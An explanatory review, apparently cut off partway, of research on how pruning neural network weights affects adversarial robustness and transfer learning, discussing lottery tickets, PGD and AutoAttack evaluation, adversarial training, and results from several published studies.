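# How weight pruning affects the adversarial robustness and transfer learning of deep networks

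## Pruning, adversarial attacks and transfer learning

Pruning removes parameters from a neural network to make it smaller, faster or cheaper to run. Most parameters are weights, the numbers by which a network multiplies its inputs and intermediate results. Training sets their values. ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has over 23 million parameters, and the language model GPT-3 has up to 175 billion (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, 2023). Phones, cars and small devices often lack the memory or energy for networks this large.

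Engineers usually judge a pruned network by its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs it classifies correctly. In *Lost in Pruning*, Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues (2021) cite methods that remove 89% of the weights from ResNet56, a smaller image classifier, while keeping comparable accuracy. They ask whether test accuracy is enough to show that the pruned network is as good as the original.

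Pruning can change which classes a network gets wrong, even when its mean accuracy falls only slightly. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing half of the weights lowered mean accuracy only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy in 170 of the classes shifted by a statistically significant amount relative to the overall figure. For anyone who deploys a pruned network, its resistance to inputs that an attacker has altered and its ability to adapt to a new task are at least as important as these shifts.

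### Pruning as a search for a mask

Write θ for a network's p parameters, and let the mask m be a list of p zeros and ones, one for each parameter. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written θ ⊙ m, keeps every weight whose mask entry is 1 and sets the others to zero. The sparsity s is the share of weights removed, so k = p(1 − s) weights stay: 90% sparsity leaves one weight in ten. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey and benchmark, state the problem as finding

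m* = arg min Σᵢ L(θ ⊙ m, xᵢ, yᵢ), over all masks m with at most k ones.

The sum runs over the training inputs xᵢ and their correct labels yᵢ, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. The goal is to keep k weights, chosen so that the loss is as small as possible.

It is infeasible to search all the possible masks of a real network. At 90% sparsity, the number of possible masks for a single layer of 36,864 weights has more than 5,000 digits. Pruning methods therefore use shortcuts, most commonly a score for each weight. Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value and removes those below a threshold, on the assumption that small weights have the least influence on the output. This assumption is rough, because a small weight on a large input can matter more than a large weight on an input near zero. Some methods therefore multiply the weight's absolute value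 by the typical size of its input, and others estimate how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed.

The standard sequence is to train, prune and fine-tune. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) trained each network normally, removed the weights below a threshold, and then retrained the remaining weights to compensate. On AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, this cut the number of parameters from 61 million to 6.7 million without changing the error rate. Much of this reduction depended on retraining. About half of the connections could be removed without retraining before accuracy fell, compared with about eight in nine with retraining and several rounds of pruning. Retraining took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training.

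Two networks with the same overall sparsity can differ considerably in how their remaining weights are distributed across layers. In the pruned AlexNet, 84% of the weights in the first layer remained, compared with 9% in the largest layer. Networks with the same sparsity can also differ in how they were pruned. One-shot pruning removes all the weights at once, while iterative pruning alternates between pruning and retraining. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, 64% are left after two rounds and about 11% after ten.

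Networks can also be pruned before or during training. Methods that prune before training score the random starting weights, for instance by how much the loss would change without them, and then train only the sparse network, which avoids the computation needed to train the dense one. Methods that prune during training update the weights and the mask together. Some add a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and others repeatedly drop weak connections and grow new ones elsewhere. Pruning after training remains the most popular choice, according to Cheng and colleagues. For the largest models, developers often skip the retraining because it takes too much computation, and instead correct the remaining weights with methods that need less.

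### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Training a sparse network from scratch would avoid the need to train a large one first, but the sparse network usually ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that such networks lack the right starting weights. They hypothesised that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork which, trained alone from its original starting weights, matches the dense network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training steps. They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket.

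To find a winning ticket, Frankle and Carbin initialised a network at random, trained it, removed the smallest weights, and reset the remaining weights to their values before training. They repeated the cycle until the network was as sparse as they wanted. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, tickets with 21% of the weights learned faster than the full network, and tickets with 3.6% still matched its accuracy. When they kept the same connections but drew new random starting weights, the sparse networks learned more slowly and lost accuracy after little pruning, so the pattern of connections alone could not explain the result.

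These first experiments used small networks and small images. On larger networks such as ResNet-50, resetting to the initial weights does not reliably work, so researchers instead rewind to weights from early in training. The definition of a winning ticket also covers only clean accuracy, so a ticket may not match the dense network in other respects.

### Unstructured and structured pruning

The following example shows what difference the shape of the mask makes. Image networks consist largely of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image or the previous layer's output. Suppose a layer has 64 filters and 64 input channels, where each channel is one map of features from the previous layer. If every filter has a 3 by 3 grid of weights for each channel, the layer has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights.

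Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the layer. At 90% sparsity, about 3,686 of the example layer's weights remain, scattered irregularly, and all 64 filters may still be in use. To take advantage of the zeros, a computer has to record the positions of the remaining weights. *Non-Structured DNN Weight Pruning* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a common storage format that needs 2n + r + 1 numbers for n remaining weights in a matrix of r rows. With one row per filter, the example layer needs 7,437 numbers, so a tenfold cut in weights becomes roughly a fivefold cut in stored numbers. The network may not run any faster. Ma and colleagues cut the number of weights in AlexNet's convolutional layers by a factor of 11.2 with almost no loss of accuracy, but the network ran 20% slower on their graphics processor. Newer chips handle some regular patterns well, such as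 two zeros in every group of four weights.

Structured pruning removes whole filters, channels, layers or, in language models, attention heads. This leaves a smaller dense network, which runs faster on any hardware. Each filter produces one channel of the next layer's input, so removing a filter also removes the next layer's weights for that channel. Halving the filters in every layer therefore leaves the example layer with 32 filters and 32 input channels, or 32 × 32 × 3 × 3 = 9,216 weights, a quarter of the original number. The network as a whole also keeps about a quarter of its weights. The first and last layers keep a larger share, because the image still has three colour channels and the last layer still has one output per class.

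To reach roughly 90% sparsity this way, the layer would keep 20 filters, each with 20 input channels, for a total of 3,600 weights. That is almost as many as in the unstructured case, but the layer can now compute only 20 features instead of 64. This tighter constraint usually lowers accuracy, and *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?* (2023) notes that structured pruning typically does worse than unstructured pruning at equal sparsity. A result for one kind of pruning at 90% sparsity therefore need not hold for the other.

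### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that the network gets it wrong. In images, the change can be too small for a person to see. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and limits the change to each colour value to 8/255. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can raise or lower every value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range.

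*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed how small changes to an input add up. A unit in a network multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × a × n, where a is the average size of the weights and n is the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so for a unit that takes the whole image as input, ε = 8/255 shifts the sum by about 96a. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, because it matches the signs of the weights only about half the time.

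From this reasoning came the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which each pixel value would raise the loss, and takes one step of the full permitted size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

One step is cheap, but it assumes that the loss keeps rising in a straight line all the way to the limit. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM was built for speed and does not look for the best attack. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

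xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))].

Π denotes projection, which moves any value beyond the limit back to it. A typical CIFAR-10 attack takes 20 steps of 2/255 within the limit of 8/255, usually from a random starting point near the original image.

### Adversarial training

Natural training, the ordinary kind, minimises the loss on unaltered inputs and gives the network no reason to resist any of this. Adversarial training builds the attack into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

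min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

E stands for the average over inputs x and their labels y. The inner part finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most on a given image, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that altered image. In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem for each batch of training images, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Seven PGD steps per batch add seven rounds of gradient computation to each weight update. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, which for a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 was 95.2% after natural training and 87.3% after adversarial training.

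The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples and cut its error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but they also used FGSM to generate the test examples. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large perturbation limit overfitted to that attack and had no robustness against PGD.

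### Why a weak attack makes a network look robust

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a specified attack. It is an upper bound on the network's true robustness, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist within the allowed perturbation limit. For example, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

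PGD can also miss many adversarial examples. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. If a network assigns almost all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of that loss can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's final scores by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any predictions.

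AutoAttack combines four attacks and needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the network's output scores. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the output scores, so vanishing gradients do not hinder it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

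Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic defences. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than ten percentage points lower than originally reported. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% under the full AutoAttack ensemble. This matters for pruning because retraining a pruned network may change how confident it is. If its output scores become more extreme, it could have higher accuracy under PGD than the original dense network while being just as easy to fool.

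AutoAttack with the 8/255 limit has become the standard test for CIFAR-10, and the public ranking RobustBench uses it. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports experiments in which simple detectors identify the altered images almost perfectly, and argues that results on such small images generalise poorly to larger ones. These objections matter a great deal for claims about real attackers, but less for comparing a dense network with its pruned copy, since both face the same attack.

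### Transfer learning and shifted data

Transfer learning reuses what a network learned on one task, the upstream task, for another, the downstream task. For example, a developer might take a classifier trained on ImageNet and adapt it to recognise ten kinds of crop disease from a few thousand photographs. *How Well Do Sparse Imagenet Models Transfer?* (2021) examines pruned networks under the two main methods of transfer learning.

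Linear fine-tuning freezes the network and trains only a new final layer on the features it produces. ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, so a ten-class task needs only 20,480 new weights. Linear fine-tuning cannot restore a feature that pruning removed, even if the new task depends on it, so it tests the features that remain. Full fine-tuning trains all the remaining weights. The mask normally keeps the pruned weights at zero, but the other weights can change and form new features, so this method tests what the sparse network can still learn.

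Accuracy on shifted data is distinct from both transfer performance and adversarial robustness. The task and its labels stay the same and the network is not retrained, but the inputs differ from those seen in training because of fog, blur, sensor noise or a different camera, for example. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a standard test of this kind, ImageNet-C, with 75 combinations of corruption type and severity. ImageNet-C measures average performance over corruptions chosen without regard to the network under test, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case among small changes tailored to that network. Papers often call both "robustness", but a network can classify foggy images well and still misclassify nearly every image that PGD has altered.

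Accuracy on shifted data also cannot substitute for a measure of transfer. A network tested on foggy photographs has frozen weights, so any damage from pruning remains. Full fine-tuning on a new task updates the surviving weights and may repair that damage.

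## The case that pruning removes parameters a network needs

A pruned network can match the dense network's clean accuracy and still lack weights it needs to resist attacks or adapt to new data. Ma and colleagues raised this possibility at the end of their comparison of structured and unstructured pruning. They argued that networks for uses such as autonomous driving and medical imaging, where labelled data are scarce and developers rely on transfer learning, need enough parameters for both domain transfer and adversarial robustness. At equal clean accuracy, structured pruning leaves more weights than unstructured pruning, so it may be the safer choice.

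Ma and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis and ran no transfer or attack experiments. They expected it to be hard to work out how many parameters are enough, but their pruning results show how many more weights structured pruning leaves. The table gives the share of weights left in the convolutional layers when both methods reach the same clean accuracy, to within 0.2 percentage points. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and LeNet-5 is a small network for reading them.

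| Network and data | Unstructured | Structured | Structured ÷ unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 8.9% | 19.6% | 2.20 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 15.6% | 39.8% | 2.55 |
| MobileNet-V2, CIFAR-10 | 16.4% | 20.4% | 1.24 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% | 2.0% | 1.15 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.15 |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.30 |

On ImageNet, structured pruning leaves more than twice as many weights as unstructured pruning. On the smaller data sets it leaves only 15% to 30% more, so any benefit from the extra weights would probably be small there. The extra weights may also contribute little, because structured pruning keeps or removes whole filters and so keeps some weights that unstructured pruning would discard as unimportant. A developer who wants more weights can also stop unstructured pruning earlier.

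Ma and colleagues support the hypothesis with two citations. For domain transfer, they cite Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang (2018), *Learning and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks, Going Beyond Two Layers*. For robustness, they cite Ye, Xu and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Robustness vs. Model Compression, or Both?*, under an earlier title. Four researchers worked on both that paper and Ma and colleagues' own, so the robustness citation is not independent support. Ma and colleagues add that developers usually choose VGG networks and deep ResNets for transfer learning rather than the compact MobileNet. These networks differ in design as well as size, so this preference is weak evidence about the effect of parameter count.

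### What the learning theory proves

Allen-Zhu and colleagues asked which functions a neural network can provably learn, and how large it has to be. In their setup, inputs x and labels y come from a fixed but unknown distribution D, and a small two-layer "target" network with smooth activation functions predicts the labels with an expected loss of OPT. The learner is a wider two-layer network with m hidden units. It starts from random weights and is trained only on examples from D, using stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch.

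Their first theorem states that for every sufficiently small ε there is a width M₀ such that, if m ≥ M₀ and there are enough training examples, then with high probability over the random starting weights

average over training steps t of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎∼D[ L(F(x; Wₜ), y) ] ≤ OPT + ε.

Here F is the learner and Wₜ its weights at step t. M₀ grows polynomially with 1/ε and with the complexity of the target's activation functions. The number of examples required barely depends on the network's width m. A second theorem covers three-layer networks trained with weight decay and an added penalty on the weights. Training brings their loss to at most (1 + γ)OPT + ε₀ with a probability of at least 99%, where γ can be any constant up to 1/4 and ε₀ is a small error.

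Width helps training because it makes good solutions plentiful. A wide enough network very probably has a good set of weights close to every point that training passes through, so training does not get stuck.

These theorems do not cover domain transfer, because the training and test examples come from the same distribution D and there is no second task. Allen-Zhu and colleagues use "generalization" to mean low error on new examples from D, whereas Ma and colleagues describe "generality" as the ability to move to another domain. The theorems give a sufficient width but do not prove that a narrower network would fail, and they do not cover the removal of weights after training.

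A footnote by Allen-Zhu and colleagues supports nearly the opposite of that last claim, for which Ma's group cites them. It refers to earlier experiments in which trained, overparameterised networks could often be compressed to far fewer parameters without generalising any worse. Training such small networks directly gave poorer results because they were harder to optimise. On this account, the extra parameters help during training but are largely unnecessary afterwards.

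These theorems could still support a weaker argument that pruning hurts transfer. Full fine-tuning is another round of training, so spare width might help it find a good solution for the downstream task. But the proofs assume random starting weights, which are quite different from the weights of a pre-trained or pruned network.

### Why robustness may require a larger network

The case for robustness has a better foundation. Mądry and colleagues explained it with a picture in which a straight line separates points of two classes on a plane. A square around each point represents all the changes that an attacker may make. A robust classifier has to keep every square entirely on the correct side, but the straight line may cut through some of them. The boundary then has to bend around the squares, and a network needs more capacity to represent this more complicated boundary.

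They tested this on MNIST, starting with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer, four in its second and 64 units in a hidden layer, and then repeatedly doubling its size. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the networks grew, adversarial training reached a lower loss on the attacked images. After training against PGD, the smallest networks assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same size became accurate classifiers when trained on unmodified images.

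Mądry and colleagues attributed the failure to a lack of capacity, but their experiment does not show whether a small network has no robust solution or has one that training cannot find. Pruning can help distinguish these explanations because it produces a small network by removing weights from a larger one, instead of starting with a small one. The experiment also does not yield a formula relating robustness to the number of parameters. A later theorem, the law of robustness, is an attempt to provide one.

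### Pruning and adversarial training together

Ye and colleagues compared the weights of naturally and adversarially trained VGG-16 networks and found fewer weights near zero after adversarial training, which suggests that robust networks have fewer weights they can do without. When they pruned adversarially trained ResNets without retraining them, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, no better than random guessing, in almost every case. Their method therefore prunes a network gradually while adversarial training continues.

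The goal is to minimise the adversarial training loss on the condition that the weights θᵢ of each layer i belong to a set Sᵢ. This set contains every arrangement of weights that meets the layer's pruning budget, such as "at most αᵢ filters contain nonzero weights". Ordinary gradient descent cannot enforce such a condition, because the choice of filters is all or nothing. The alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM, gets around this by giving each layer a second copy of its weights, zᵢ. The copy always meets the budget, the original trains freely, and the method pulls the two together by repeating three steps:

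1. **Train the original.** PGD generates adversarial examples, and an optimiser adjusts θ to reduce E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] + (ρ/2) Σᵢ ‖θᵢ − zᵢ + uᵢ‖². The first term is the usual adversarial training loss. The second penalises distance from the pruned copy, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.
2. **Prune the copy.** The new zᵢ is the member of Sᵢ closest to θᵢ + uᵢ. For filter pruning, this means adding up the squared weights in each filter, keeping the αᵢ filters with the largest totals and setting the others to zero.
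3. **Update the correction.** The variable uᵢ accumulates the remaining difference between θᵢ and zᵢ. Where the two keep disagreeing, the pull becomes stronger.

Ye and colleagues set ρ to 0.001 and the number of iterations to 30. The copy zᵢ changes between iterations, so a filter that looked unimportant early on can return if adversarial training makes its weights grow. Because the loss is not convex, the method may settle on a local optimum. Ma and colleagues used the same approach with the natural training loss, then fixed the pruned weights at zero and retrained the others.

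### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To compare networks of different sizes, Ye and colleagues multiplied the number of filters or units in every layer by a width factor. The number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, so a network of width 1 has about 1/16 as many weights as one of width 4 and 1/256 as many as one of width 16. On CIFAR-10, the width-16 network is the standard ResNet-18.

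The table shows robust accuracy under PGD. "From scratch" means that a dense network of the final width was adversarially trained from random weights. The other columns show wider networks that ADMM filter pruning reduced to that width.

| Data | Final width | From scratch | Pruned from 2 | Pruned from 4 | Pruned from 8 | Pruned from 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 89.41% | 92.16% | 87.79% |
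| MNIST | 2 | 11.35% | – | 91.77% | 93.93% | 89.95% |
| MNIST | 4 | 91.38% | – | – | 94.27% | 94.77% |
| MNIST | 8 | 93.51% | – | – | – | 95.44% |
| MNIST | 16 | 94.65% | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 34.40% | 37.90% | 37.78% | 38.01% | 37.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 42.45% | – | 43.14% | 43.17% | 42.86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 44.99% | – | – | 45.49% | 47.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 47.28% | – | – | – | 48.00% |
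| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 49.31% | – | – | – | – |

Dense networks of widths 1 and 2 scored 11.35% on MNIST, the same as a network that answers "one" to every image, because 11.35% of the test digits are ones. Yet when Ye and colleagues pruned a network from width 4 to width 1, it reached 89.41% robust accuracy and 96.22% clean accuracy, within two points of the original network. Pruning from width 2 failed, but the width-2 network had already failed before it was pruned.

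On CIFAR-10, the smallest ResNet did learn from scratch, reaching 34.40% robust accuracy, and pruning raised this to about 38%. The dense ResNet-18 reached 49.31%. Less severe pruning lost much less accuracy. A network with about a quarter of the weights reached 48.00%, and one with about a sixteenth reached 47.19%. A LeNet for CIFAR-10 behaved more like the MNIST network. At width 1 it stayed at 10% when trained from scratch, while pruned versions of the same size reached 31.3% to 32.4%, compared with 38.65% for the largest dense version.

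These figures depend on the strength of PGD. Ye and colleagues checked this by generating adversarial examples on dense MNIST networks and testing them on the pruned ones. If vanishing gradients had protected a pruned network from PGD, these transferred examples should often have lowered its accuracy more than PGD run directly on it. They lowered it less in 26 of 27 combinations. An attack with a different loss function gave similar results to PGD. This is useful evidence for MNIST but falls short of a full evaluation, and Piras and colleagues later re-evaluated the method with AutoAttack. The accuracies are probably also a little too high for every network, because Ye and colleagues used the test images to decide which stage of training to report.

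### Parameters needed in training and parameters needed afterwards

Filter pruning leaves an ordinary small network, with the same layers and number of filters as a network trained from scratch at that width. The pruned MNIST network therefore proves that a network of width 1 can represent a fairly robust classifier. Ye and colleagues first say that training from scratch fails because width 1 lacks the capacity for strong robustness, but their pruned network contradicts this. They later give a better explanation, which is that the small network gets stuck at a saddle point (a flat place in the loss that is not a minimum), while larger networks usually get past it.

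Their tests of different starting weights support the second explanation. They trained the MNIST network of width 1 ten times with each combination of seven ways of drawing random starting weights and three optimisation methods. Nineteen of the 21 combinations averaged 11.35% accuracy. The Adam optimiser with uniformly distributed starting weights averaged 78.86% clean and 70.47% robust accuracy. In the remaining combination, one of the ten runs succeeded, and the averages were 19.68% clean and 19.02% robust accuracy.

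Ye and colleagues conclude that training a small robust network from scratch is extremely difficult, and that even the exceptions perform much worse than the pruned network. But they compare averages that include failed runs. If the nine failures in the second case each scored 11.35%, the successful run must have had about 94.7% clean and 88.1% robust accuracy, close to the 96.22% and 89.41% of the network pruned from width 4. Small networks trained from scratch can therefore perform almost as well as the pruned network, but their success depends heavily on how training begins.

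Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why this kind of training is fragile. In natural training with a smooth loss, two networks with almost identical weights have almost identical gradients. In adversarial training, the strongest attack on an image can change abruptly when the weights change slightly, and the gradient then jumps. Under their smoothness assumptions,

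‖∇L_ε(θ₁) − ∇L_ε(θ₂)‖ ≤ A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB,

where L_ε is the loss under attacks of size ε, and A and B describe how quickly the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. As the two sets of weights approach each other, the first term on the right goes to zero but the second does not. A larger perturbation limit ε permits larger jumps.

Adversarial training can also disable a whole layer of a small network. Many networks use units that output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every image is "dead", and adversarial training favours dead units because an attacker cannot influence them. If all the units in one layer die, the layers before it receive no gradient, and the layers after it produce the same answer for every image. This is more likely to happen in a narrow layer because it has fewer units.

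Liu and colleagues tested a remedy on the MNIST design of Ye and colleagues, with a perturbation limit of 0.4 instead of 0.3. Networks of widths 2 and 4 failed when trained with the full limit from the start, but both trained successfully, without any pruning, when the limit began at zero and rose gradually to 0.4. This is strong evidence that the small networks had robust solutions that the standard procedure could not find.

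The CIFAR-10 results give more support to the view that the finished network needs its parameters. The ResNet pruned to width 1 closed only 3.6 percentage points of the 14.9-point gap in robust accuracy between the small and large dense networks. The width before pruning hardly mattered. Networks pruned from widths 2, 4, 8 and 16 had robust accuracies between 37.78% and 38.01%, although the dense networks they came from ranged from 42.45% to 49.31%. If the small network's only problem were finding a good solution, starting from a better network should have helped more.

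A pruned network's accuracy is only a lower bound on what a network of its size can achieve, and a better method might find more robust weights for a ResNet of width 1. Still, size matters more under adversarial training than under natural training. With natural training, shrinking the ResNet from width 16 to width 1 lowered clean accuracy by 10.6 points (94.80% to 84.23%). With adversarial training, the same reduction lowered clean accuracy by 18.5 points even when pruning produced the small network, and by 25.6 points when the small network was trained from scratch.

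Pruning relies on the fact that a network can need many more parameters during training than afterward. The difference is very large on MNIST but smaller on CIFAR-10, where severe pruning removes capacity that the trained network was using.

The same distinction matters for transfer, because linear fine-tuning depends on what the remaining parameters already represent, while full fine-tuning also depends on how well they train. Ye and colleagues tested neither method, and their robustness results do not show how much pruning would affect either.

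### Do inherited starting weights help?

According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a sparse network should train well if it keeps its original starting weights. Ye and colleagues tested this on MNIST by giving a small network starting weights inherited from a larger one and training it adversarially, without further pruning. The table shows the resulting robust accuracy.

| Final width | Inherited from 2 | Inherited from 4 | Inherited from 8 | Inherited from 16 |
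|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.35% | 11.35% |
| 2 | – | 11.35% | 90.19% | 11.35% |
| 4 | – | – | 94.66% | 91.63% |
| 8 | – | – | – | 95.49% |

They conclude that a small network trained from scratch, even with inherited starting weights, cannot combine robustness with high clean accuracy. Four of the ten cells contradict this. A width-2 network failed with random weights but reached 90.19% with weights inherited from width 8. The width-4 network that inherited from width 8 had higher robust accuracy than the dense width-8 network (93.51%), and the width-8 network that inherited from width 16 had higher robust accuracy than the dense width-16 network (94.65%). Both had clean accuracy within about 0.2 points of the larger networks, so they nearly meet Frankle and Carbin's definition of a winning ticket.

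The general conclusion holds only for width 1, where all four attempts failed. Even there the evidence is limited, because Ye and colleagues report only one result per cell, and their other experiment showed how much the outcome can vary between random starts.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, repeated the test with small and large networks. With 80% of its weights removed, a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers again assigned every image to the same class. They did find winning tickets in VGG-16. On CIFAR-10, a ticket with 80% sparsity reached 45.73% robust accuracy after 60 passes through the training data, compared with 44.78% for the dense network after 100. Its clean accuracy was slightly lower, at 76.48% against 77.21%.

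Li and colleagues blame the earlier failure on the small network's limited capacity. Given the pruned and gradually trained networks above, "too small to train reliably" is a better description than "too small to be robust". The two experiments also leave very different numbers of weights. Their dense VGG-16 has about 30 million parameters, so the ticket still has about 6 million at 80% sparsity, while the MNIST network of width 1 has roughly 13,000. One can therefore infer little about trainability from sparsity without knowing the size of the original network.

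They selected the CIFAR-10 tickets by pruning a network trained on FGSM examples, which had 89% accuracy under FGSM but only 0.4% under 20 steps of PGD. After retraining with PGD, these tickets performed almost as well as tickets from a network trained with PGD throughout. The dense network evidently did not have to be robust itself for pruning to identify which connections to keep.

Other researchers have found robust tickets in different ways. *Finding Dynamics Preserving Adversarial Winning Tickets* (2022) describes a method that picks the subnetwork at initialisation and then trains it adversarially. The method was not tested on large data sets such as ImageNet because it needs a lot of computation. Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, found that pruned networks that kept their trained weights became more robust after retraining than networks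 with the same structure and new random weights.

Published results differ on which procedure is best. The 2023 review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* describes one study that obtained good robustness from tickets found by iterative unstructured pruning, and another in which fine-tuning the pruned network worked better than resetting it to a winning ticket. The failures at width 1 therefore do not establish whether lottery tickets exist under adversarial training in general.

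### Filter, column and irregular pruning

Ye and colleagues also compared three types of pruning on CIFAR-10: filter pruning; column pruning, which removes the weights at the same position in every filter of a layer; and unstructured pruning, which they call "irregular". They pruned VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from width 16 to the sizes of widths 1, 2, 4 and 8. Filter pruning gave the lowest clean and robust accuracy. Irregular pruning gave the highest, and its accuracy stayed fairly stable as the networks became smaller. They attribute the ranking to the extra constraint that filter pruning imposes, and suggest that sparsity also reduces overfitting, which is more severe in adversarial training.

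This comparison is between networks with equal numbers of weights, and it seems to count against structured pruning. But Ma and colleagues' hypothesis is about networks with equal clean accuracy, where structured pruning leaves more weights. Testing it would require comparing the robustness of networks with the same clean accuracy.

Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough version of this test. They pruned adversarially trained networks in one step, retrained them adversarially and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 30% of its filters pruned had 83.62% clean and 46.61% robust accuracy, while one with 90% of its individual weights pruned had 83.89% and 47.09%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 42.68% and 14.91% for filter pruning, and 42.21% and 17.26% for weight pruning.

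In both pairs, the two networks have nearly equal clean accuracy, but the filter-pruned network keeps at least about half of the original weights, while the other keeps a tenth. The filter-pruned network is still no more robust, and on Tiny-ImageNet it is 2.35 points worse. These results don't support the hypothesis, but two pairs of networks cannot refute it, especially since the difference on CIFAR-10 is only half a point.

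Another difficulty is that Ma and colleagues pruned naturally trained networks, which are trained without adversarial examples. Ye and colleagues found that naturally trained ResNets had 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every width from 1 to 16. The widest had about 256 times as many weights as the narrowest but was not measurably more robust, so the additional weights that structured pruning leaves are unlikely to protect a naturally trained network.

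## The case that pruning is harmless or protective

If extra weights do not protect a naturally trained network, removing them may do no harm. Some researchers argue that pruning even makes a network harder to attack. Each layer multiplies an attacker's change by its weights, so a network with fewer weights should magnify the change less. Pruning may also act as regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit accidental details of the training images that an attacker might otherwise exploit.

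The argument about magnification rests on the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. Suppose a network's score for the correct class exceeds its score for another class by a margin m, and L is the Lipschitz constant of that difference in scores. A change of size r can reduce the margin by at most L × r, so no change smaller than m/L can make the other class win. With a margin of 6 and L = 3, this safe distance is 2. If pruning lowers L to 2 without changing the margin, the safe distance grows to 3. If pruning also halves the margin, the distance shrinks to 1.5. The argument therefore works only if pruning reduces L by a larger factor than it reduces the margin.

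### Theory for linear classifiers and deep networks

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, began with a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of w · x. They assumed two equally common classes and the same clean accuracy t on both, and derived

r∞ ≤ (t/2) · w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / (ε‖w‖₁) and r₂ = (t/2) · w · (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖w‖₂.

Here r∞ is the accuracy when an attacker may shift every input value by ε, and r₂ is the average distance to the decision boundary, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages of the correctly classified inputs in the two classes, ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

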